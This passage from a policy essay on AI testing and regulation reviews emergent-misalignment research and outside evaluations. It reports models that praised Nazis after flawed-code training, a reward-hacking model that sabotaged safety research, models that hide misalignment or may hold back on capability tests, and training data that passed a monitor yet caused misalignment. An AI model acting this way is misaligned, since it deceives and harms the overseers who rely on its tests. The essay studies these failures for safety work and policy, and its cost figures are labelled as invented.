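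Another of the ten gaps concerns irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models. The committee observes that developers in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, make most of the leading models. It is therefore also gathering evidence on a global AI safety convention, which it wants Britain to pursue in 2027.

The irreversibility of publishing weights could also justify separate cutoffs for open and hosted models. In the earlier example, the loss from a dangerous model was only 17.5% as large if its developer hosted it as if the weights were public. If missing an open model counts as a loss of 10, missing a hosted one counts as 1.75. Assume the error rates in the invented study are the same for both kinds of model. For open models, the loss is then 42 with the 10²⁵ cutoff and 93 with the 10²⁶ cutoff. For hosted models, it is about 26 with the 10²⁵ cutoff and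 19 with the 10²⁶ cutoff. A legislature that accepted these figures would set a cutoff ten times lower for models whose weights the developer intends to publish.

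## Emergent misalignment, a finding made with no decision in view

Legislators can only write rules for dangers that somebody has already described. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described one they had not been looking for, which they called emergent misalignment. They had trained GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that then powered most versions of ChatGPT, to write code with security flaws. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the retrained model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It wrote that AI should rule the world, praised the Nazis and suggested poisoning a user's husband.

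### How the team found it

Betley works at Truthful AI, a non-profit led by Owain Evans. The team was studying whether models can describe their own behaviour, and had trained models on examples of risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. The models then described themselves as bold, although the word "risk" did not appear in the training data.

The team next trained a model on 6,000 requests for simple programs, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. Afterwards the model rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100, and its alignment with human values at 40. Earlier models had described themselves fairly accurately, so the team tested whether this one really was misaligned. It refused to give them a napalm recipe, and gave malicious answers only when they asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored.

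Betley told Quanta Magazine that emergent misalignment was "a totally accidental finding". The commentary *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes him explaining that the models were left over from the earlier project.

Before publishing, the team hid their results in a long list of possible ones and asked other researchers how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the admiration for Hitler. The survey was small, but like the forecasts attached to Active Site's laboratory trial, it recorded expectations in advance, so Evans could cite it when people later said they had expected the result all along.

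### The controls

The retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never did. The team varied the training data to find out what caused the change. Evans describes the main comparisons in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*.

| Training data | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user did not ask for | Misaligned some of the time |
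| Secure code | Normal |
| Insecure code that the user asked for, with a reason | Almost always normal |
| Compliance with harmful requests ("jailbreaking") | Almost always normal |
| Insecure code only after a trigger in the request | Misaligned only with the trigger |
| Number lists containing 666, 911 and similar | Misaligned if the question resembled the training data |

The third row is the most informative. The code was just as insecure, but a user who wants flawed examples for a computer security class is not being deceived. The harm therefore seems to come from what the answer implies about whoever wrote it, rather than from the flawed code itself. The comparison with jailbreaking shows that training on insecure code had not simply removed the model's refusals, because the model still refused most harmful requests.

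The effect also varied between models. It was weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo and stronger in GPT-4.1, while GPT-4o mini showed it only when asked for code. In an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans suggests that weaker models may not understand why an undisclosed flaw is malicious. A developer that first tested its training data on a small, cheap model could therefore have missed the problem.

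### Rival explanations

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. Some think the training strengthens a bad character that the model had already learned to imitate. Others emphasise the intention that the data imply, or the mechanics of training.

The evidence for a bad character comes mainly from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad data. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits this activity into features that people can try to interpret. The most influential feature was usually active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models, so the feature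 helps cause the misalignment. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned many characters from its original training text. Playing a bad one makes the model more likely to write insecure code, so training on such code strengthens that character, including its other habits.

This leaves open why the model doesn't learn to be malicious only about code. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, found that a model can learn only the narrow habit if its trainers add a suitable penalty. Without the penalty, general misalignment is the easier solution because it fits the training data better and is more robust to small disturbances. The two accounts are compatible because they address different questions, namely what the model learns and why training favours it.

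### What the companies did with it

Wang and colleagues also took a model trained on insecure code and cut its misalignment score from 17.7% to 0.1% by training it further on 120 examples of secure code. They proposed monitoring internal features as an early warning, because the "toxic persona" feature became more active when 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

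Anthropic tested whether the effect would appear in conditions closer to its own training. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the company trained a Claude model on programming tasks, some of which the model could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also became misaligned in ways unrelated to programming and tried to sabotage safety research. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, after standard corrective training the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming.

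Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is allowed. Cheating then no longer implies a bad character, much as writing insecure code did not when the user had asked for it. Anthropic has also reported that an effective prompt can be hard to choose in advance and that longer training weakened the benefit in some cases.

Both companies also found unintended misalignment in models they were already using internally. These were "helpful-only" models, which developers train to answer every request and use in capability tests. Evans says that Anthropic's had some malicious tendencies. OpenAI's helpful-only version of GPT-4o gave vulnerable users dangerous advice without being asked, and its researchers had not known this. Such misalignment could distort capability tests, because a model that secretly held back would seem less dangerous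 than it was.

Evans also says that Anthropic tracks internal signs of traits such as deception when it documents a new model, though he does not know whether it uses the technique he helped develop. These are all uses in research, training and monitoring, and they do not show whether any law, safety framework or release decision cites the finding.

### Data that passes inspection

Inspecting the training data and removing anything harmful can fail to prevent emergent misalignment. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a stress test at Anthropic, Claude wrote data that passed a monitor like the company's own and still made a small research model misaligned. Because Claude could practise against the monitor, the result shows that such data exist, but not that a developer is likely to collect them by accident. Anthropic also has other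 defences.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found a problem that can arise without an attacker who has access to the monitor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues trained a small model on examples of cheating at minor tasks, under an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned answers under that instruction 6.7% of the time, about as often as before training. When they mixed in ordinary answers to similar tasks, so that only 20% of the examples involved cheating, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate under a normal instruction did not change.

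Clean data can make things worse by tying the cheating to the special instruction. In the cheating examples, the task and the instruction always appear together, so nothing in the data links the cheating to the instruction in particular. The clean examples contain the same kind of task without the instruction or the cheating, and this contrast creates the link. A harmless version of the experiment shows the effect more clearly. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, it answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael.

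A developer can therefore check two batches of data separately, find little wrong with either, and still get a misaligned model by combining them. The special instruction was a form of inoculation prompting, so the experiment also shows that this remedy can leave a model misaligned in a narrower set of situations.

### The case for research without a decision

Researchers can design a test around a decision only if somebody has already identified the danger to test for. Before February 2025, testing for emergent misalignment would have required someone to worry that training a model on flawed code might make it praise Hitler, and the researchers in the survey did not have that worry. Yet the finding is relevant to the choices developers constantly make about training data.

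A good test programme includes some open-ended questioning, but the only decision rule for such questioning is to investigate whatever looks odd, which amounts to setting aside a budget for exploratory research. Betley's team also had to be free to change the subject, because their project was about self-knowledge and a strict plan would have ended when the model gave itself 40 out of 100. Following up took little extra work because the model already existed.

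Evans's team later discovered, also by accident, that training a model to use obsolete names for birds could make it answer as though it lived in the nineteenth century. In his talk, Evans asked whether researchers could learn to predict such effects instead of finding them by chance. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) attempts this by rating training data on four characteristics that earlier experiments had linked to broad misalignment, which researchers could not have chosen before someone found the effect.

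The case against relying on such findings is also strong. A surprising result in a setting that the researchers chose does not show how often the effect occurs elsewhere, or what to do about it. Evans calls the original setup "somewhat artificial". Changing the set of questions lowered the misalignment rate from 20% to 5.9%. In OpenAI's experiments, mild misalignment appeared only when about 75% of the code examples were insecure, though with health advice, 25% bad examples was enough. Wang and colleagues also found much weaker effects with data written by people. Models trained on it became broadly misaligned only if they had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with.

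Anthropic's experiment partly answers this objection by showing that the effect can arise in realistic training. But OpenAI found no broad misalignment when it trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, only more deception and sabotage of oversight. Neither experiment shows how often the effect occurs, which a company needs to know to choose a policy.

### A follow-up for one decision

Some AI companies let customers retrain a model on their own data. Betley and colleagues were in effect such customers, since they retrained an OpenAI model from outside the company. Companies that offer this service face the decision of whether to test every retrained model for misalignment before the customer can use it.

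If the company already screens customers' data and will test any model whose data look suspicious, the head of the retraining service would only have to decide whether to test the other models too. We already know misalignment can happen, so the study has to measure how many of those other models are misaligned.

The costs below are invented. A test costs $20, and a misaligned model that reaches users does $50,000 of harm on average. Each alarm, true or false, costs $500 in review and delay. The test catches 80% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. If a share *p* of the models is misaligned, then per model:

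- testing prevents harm worth 0.8 × 50,000 × *p* = 40,000*p*
- testing costs 20 + 500 × [0.8*p* + 0.02 × (1 − *p*)] = 30 + 390*p*

The two are equal when *p* is about 0.00076, or 1 in 1,320. Testing is worthwhile if misalignment is more common than this result threshold.

To estimate *p*, the company could test 5,000 models retrained on unsuspicious data, taking only one from each customer so that near-copies do not count as separate evidence. It would investigate every alarm. Because the test misses a fifth of misaligned models, 5,000 tests are as informative as 4,000 perfect ones. If the company confirmed no cases, the 3/*n* rule would put the true rate below 3 in 4,000, or 1 in 1,333, just under the threshold.

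| Confirmed cases in 5,000 | What the study shows | Action if the company presumes danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The rate is below the threshold | Stop routine tests |
| 1 to 6 | Inconclusive | Keep testing |
| 7 or more | The rate is above the threshold | Keep testing |

With one confirmed case, the best estimate is 1 in 4,000, and a company that minimised its expected costs would stop testing. A company that presumes danger would continue, because the upper bound would be about 1 in 840.

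The study would cost about $150,000: $100,000 for the tests and $50,000 for about 100 false alarms. If customers retrain 100,000 such models a year, testing them all costs about $3 million, so a clean result would pay for the study in less than three weeks.

The number of tests needed depends heavily on the estimated harm. If a misaligned model does only $5,000 of damage, the threshold rises to about 1 in 120, and the company can stop after about 450 clean tests. It should therefore settle the harm estimate before paying for 5,000 tests.

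The 80% detection rate is the least secure assumption. If a retrained model gives misaligned answers 5.9% of the time, 50 answers have a 95% chance of including at least one. But some models misbehave only in particular contexts. Evans describes a model trained on recipes that were normal except for the fish dishes, which contained undisclosed poisons. It gave sensible advice on making money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo when the question mentioned the maritime industry. The test therefore needs both a standard set of questions and questions that resemble each customer's data. The company should also run the test on models it has deliberately misaligned, in both general and hidden ways, to measure its detection rate.

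If the test confirms misalignment, the company might not have to refuse the customer, since a little more training on good data may repair the model. It would then have to repeat the test with questions like the customer's, because Evans warns that such repairs can leave the misalignment in the context that produced it.

### Research that chooses a training method

An experiment can have an exact decision rule and still be of very little use to a regulator or a release committee. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures in small models, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a model for about half an hour. The method was then scored on how much of the gap it had closed between the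 original model's performance and perfect performance. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified.

The agents' best methods improved on the original model for all ten failures, on tests the agents had not seen. They also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven failures that the researchers had submitted ideas for. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

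A developer that wants a less sycophantic model can use these results to choose a method, but not to decide how much sycophancy is acceptable in a released model or who should check for it. The approach also requires a benchmark for each failure, and before February 2025 nobody had one for emergent misalignment.

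## How companies and governments responded to published test findings

OpenAI and Anthropic both used their own research to build on the discovery of emergent misalignment. Companies usually respond less visibly when outsiders publish evidence of danger in a particular model. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, found an adequate public response from the company to only 25 of 179 serious findings.

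### What counted as a response

The team collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. From the 1,120 findings in these reports, it kept the adverse ones that concerned an identifiable model or developer and pointed to a credible hazard. The team judged hazards by the developers' own safety frameworks, so a company cannot easily object that it was held to someone else's standard.

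| Group of findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse and trackable | 211 |
| Also met the criteria for significant risk, set beforehand | 179 |
| Of those 179, had a specific and proportionate company response | 25 (14.0%) |
| Of the 211, had documented policy uptake | 40 (19.0%) |
| Of those 40, involved binding action | 1 |

A response counted only if the company took a specific measure, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and publicly credited the finding. The other 154 findings therefore include those that companies ignored and any they acted on without publicly crediting them.

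Governments did slightly better on paper, but in 39 of the 40 cases of policy uptake they did nothing binding.

### What a missing response can mean

Companies acted on 14% of the serious findings and publicly credited the finding for the change. The share they acted on without giving public credit is unknown. If companies give credit half the time they act, they acted on 28% of the serious findings. They acted on more than half only if they gave credit in fewer than 28% of those cases.

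Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public reporting of AI audits is inconsistent, so a count of company and government responses to test findings probably misses some. Companies may also prefer not to publicize a weakness they have just fixed. The count could also be too high, since a company can credit an outside tester for a change it had already planned.

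The 86% of findings without an adequate public response is not the share of dangers that companies left unfixed. Not every finding needs its own response, since a tenth report of a known flaw may add nothing and one new safeguard may address several findings. Findings from the summer of 2026 were also only a few months old when the study came out.

The study also leaves out one of the main ways tests affect decisions, because it counts only adverse findings. A good result informs a release too if the company would have held the model back after a bad one. The Belfer figures also exclude companies' responses to internal tests, which make up most of the tests they rely on. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 of the developers' system cards and classes 68% of them as internal.

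The figures show that outsiders usually cannot verify a response. An unannounced fix looks the same from outside as no fix, so an official deciding whether voluntary testing is enough has to treat the two alike.

### Two findings that changed something

Outsiders reviewed OpenAI's worst-case tests for gpt-oss before it published the weights, and OpenAI acted on half of their recommendations. That is much higher than 14%, but the two rates are hardly comparable. The reviewers recommended improvements to a test, which took OpenAI some days of work, while an adverse finding about a model may require a delay or a new safeguard.

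According to *Check Before Launch*, in which the think tank Third Way argues for mandatory testing, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. No systematic evaluation had shown that Fable 5 was riskier than other models.

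The jailbreak changed the decision because people with the power to act learned of it and were willing to act. Nobody had written a decision rule, and the decision was quick but hard to defend, because a government that suspends one model over a jailbreak needs a reason for leaving rival models on sale. A rule agreed beforehand could have supplied that reason or shown that none existed.

### Would naming a decision have helped?

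The response rate may be low because most tests do not address a decision that someone has to make. If so, evaluators could raise it by designing tests around specific decisions. The Belfer headline figures are not enough to check this explanation, because they do not separate findings by whether the evaluators had named a decision beforehand.

A researcher could check whether each of the 449 reports named a decider, a set of options and a result threshold before giving its results. Simply comparing responses to the reports that did and didn't would be misleading, because evaluators who know which decision is pending have often been invited by the company, and a company that invites testers is probably more willing to listen to them. A fair comparison would be between invited tests with a named decision and invited tests without one, on dangers of similar severity.

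The sample is also small. Suppose half of the 179 serious findings came from tests with a named decision, and those findings were three times as likely to get a response. Given the observed average of 14%, the two response rates would be 21% and 7%. Detecting that difference with 80% reliability takes about 95 findings in each group, slightly more than the study has. Detecting a twofold difference takes about 215 in each group, even if every finding is independent.

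A randomised trial would avoid the problem of invited testers. Before a randomly chosen half of a set of planned evaluations, the company would write down what it would do after each possible result. Researchers who did not know which half a test belonged to would later judge the response, using both confidential company records and public ones. Serious findings have averaged about four a month since 2023, and at that pace a trial large enough to detect a doubling would take more than eight years. It might still be worth starting, since evaluators now publish more.

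On Think Tanks' *What is the evidence that evaluations inform policy?*, which covers evidence from outside AI, reports that policymakers did not change their spending more when a finding was surprising, when researchers framed it favourably, or when it came from a more credible study, such as a randomised trial. This is some reason to doubt that rigour alone would make companies and governments respond more often to AI test findings. It is a weaker reason to doubt the value of designing a test around a specific decision, because that can affect whether the result answers the policymaker's question.

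### The argument over benchmarks

In 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, invited proposals for improving tests of AI capabilities, arguing that the tests were not on track to fill the role people expected of them. A critic on a forum went further and doubted that the whole effort was useful. The critic argued that companies' safety frameworks were "safety-washing", that nobody needed to know more about current models to respond appropriately, and that tests such as Cybench (hacking puzzles) and RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) could yield "no decision-relevant conclusions".

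The funder answered that the two benchmarks were imperfect but useful measures of skills that matter for cyberattacks and automated AI research. It said they fed into safety frameworks and proposals for regulation and gave some evidence about the likelihood of a catastrophe, but would not show exactly what anyone should do. Future tests would have to be harder and more robust before anyone could rely on them. The funder also did not see AI companies as the main audience or think voluntary frameworks should govern releases in the long run.

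Both positions make sense if the people deciding start with different beliefs about how likely the model is to be dangerous. The invented test described earlier catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, and the action threshold is 5%. Somebody who starts out 60% sure that a model is dangerous will still put the chance at 16% after a clean result, so they will want safeguards whatever the test finds. If they start at 0.5%, even an alarm will raise their estimate to only 2.2%, which is too low to justify safeguards. The test can change the decision only for people who start between about 1.2% and 30%.

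A critic who thinks the current path of AI development is unsurvivable puts the risk far above that range, so the tests are worthless to this critic, but they may still be useful to a regulator who is unsure. The critic's objection to the particular benchmarks is stronger. A score on hacking puzzles can't serve as a warning until someone has connected it to an attack and decided what score matters, which is most of the work in Gekker and colleagues' four steps.

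The funder's answer also needs to include a decision-maker other than the companies. The Belfer study found that governments took binding action on one finding in three and a half years, so for most of that time governments, the intended audience, either lacked the power to act on test results or did not use it.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, examined the leading developers' disclosures and found many results too vague to inform policy. Companies also rarely tested a model both with and without its safeguards. A regulator needs both results to decide whether to require the safeguards. A model that is harmless without them doesn't need them, but if it is dangerous without them and harmless with them, the safeguards have to stay, and the regulator should ask how easily someone could remove them.

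### A finding that nobody has to answer

Even a well-designed test can fail to change anything if the company has no duty to reply. The Belfer Center team compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concluded that AI needs formal mechanisms, modelled on those sectors, for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. Brundage and colleagues, who also include Casper, likewise find in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI gets less outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and food.

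The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations. When it sends one to the Secretary of Transportation, however, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. By contrast, a drug manufacturer that receives a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration normally has 15 working days to explain how it will correct the violations, and the agency can take it to court if it does not.

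The transport model would be an easy place to start for AI. A developer would have to state within a fixed time whether it accepts a serious finding, what it will do about it, and its reasons for anything it rejects. Four serious findings a month across the whole industry would not create much paperwork. The duty to respond would show whether the 154 findings without an adequate public response were ignored, disputed or dealt with privately, though it would not force a company to repair anything.

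Existing rules only partly require companies to respond to test findings. The European AI Office can request corrective measures, and California's law mainly requires disclosure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer Illinois law, SB 315, which requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with these requirements. An audit can show that a company followed its procedures, but a company can do that without answering a tester who has found that its model is dangerous.

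*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' own safety policies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that they fell well short. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that some frameworks lack numerical thresholds or do not make clear who has the authority to decide. In the latter case, an evaluator could not say in advance whose decision a test is meant to inform.

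If companies must respond to every serious finding but access stays voluntary, they have a new reason to keep testers out. Legislators would have to require both access and responses, or the duty to respond might at first lead to fewer findings.

### What developers want from outside tests

Developers describe outside tests mainly as a check on their own conclusions. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that such tests "confirm or provide additional evidence" for its claims about capabilities and safeguards, protect against blind spots and build trust. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives much the same purpose. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes a process in which internal teams first assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards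 are adequate, and outsiders may support either stage.

Confirmation from an outside test is valuable only if the company would act differently when the outsiders disagree. These accounts tie outside tests to real decisions more closely than most published findings do, but they explain what a supporting result contributes better than what a contrary one would change. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, another paper Casper co-authored, find that companies increasingly rely on outside tests before release but often give the testers limited access, little information and little time. Such tests will tend to miss dangers and therefore to confirm the company's own assessment.

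Commercial pressure is a third explanation for the low response rate, and it can affect testers before they have any findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports in September that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. The institute did test Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, so it was not shut out permanently. But a tester that depends on a company to grant access each time has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says that independent evaluation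 relies on the "goodwill" of a few companies.

The three explanations make different predictions. If poor test design is the main obstacle, findings tied to a named decision should get more responses, even from companies with no duty to reply. If the lack of a duty to reply matters most, responses should become more common in Europe now that the AI Office can enforce the rules. If commercial pressure dominates, companies should respond mostly to findings they can fix with little expense or delay, so they might add a filter but would seldom postpone a launch. Sorting the 25 adequate responses by the expense and delay they caused would be a quick first check of the commercial explanation.

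### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access much like that of employees. More than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and publish their methods and the terms of their access. These conditions would make findings more credible and harder to suppress, but would help less with turning findings into decisions.

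*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluators are not truly independent and that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from companies. The second criticism is right about systems where a model stays on sale until an outsider proves it dangerous, but it does not apply to every evaluation. For example, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because its own tests could not rule out that the model was dangerous.

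In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes putting more of the burden on developers by having them state their safety claims, which evaluators would then publicly try to verify or falsify. A company that has justified a release by claiming, for example, that its monitoring would catch sabotage cannot easily dismiss a failed test of that monitoring as outside research with no bearing on its decision. The company would still have to say beforehand what it will do if the claim turns out to be false.
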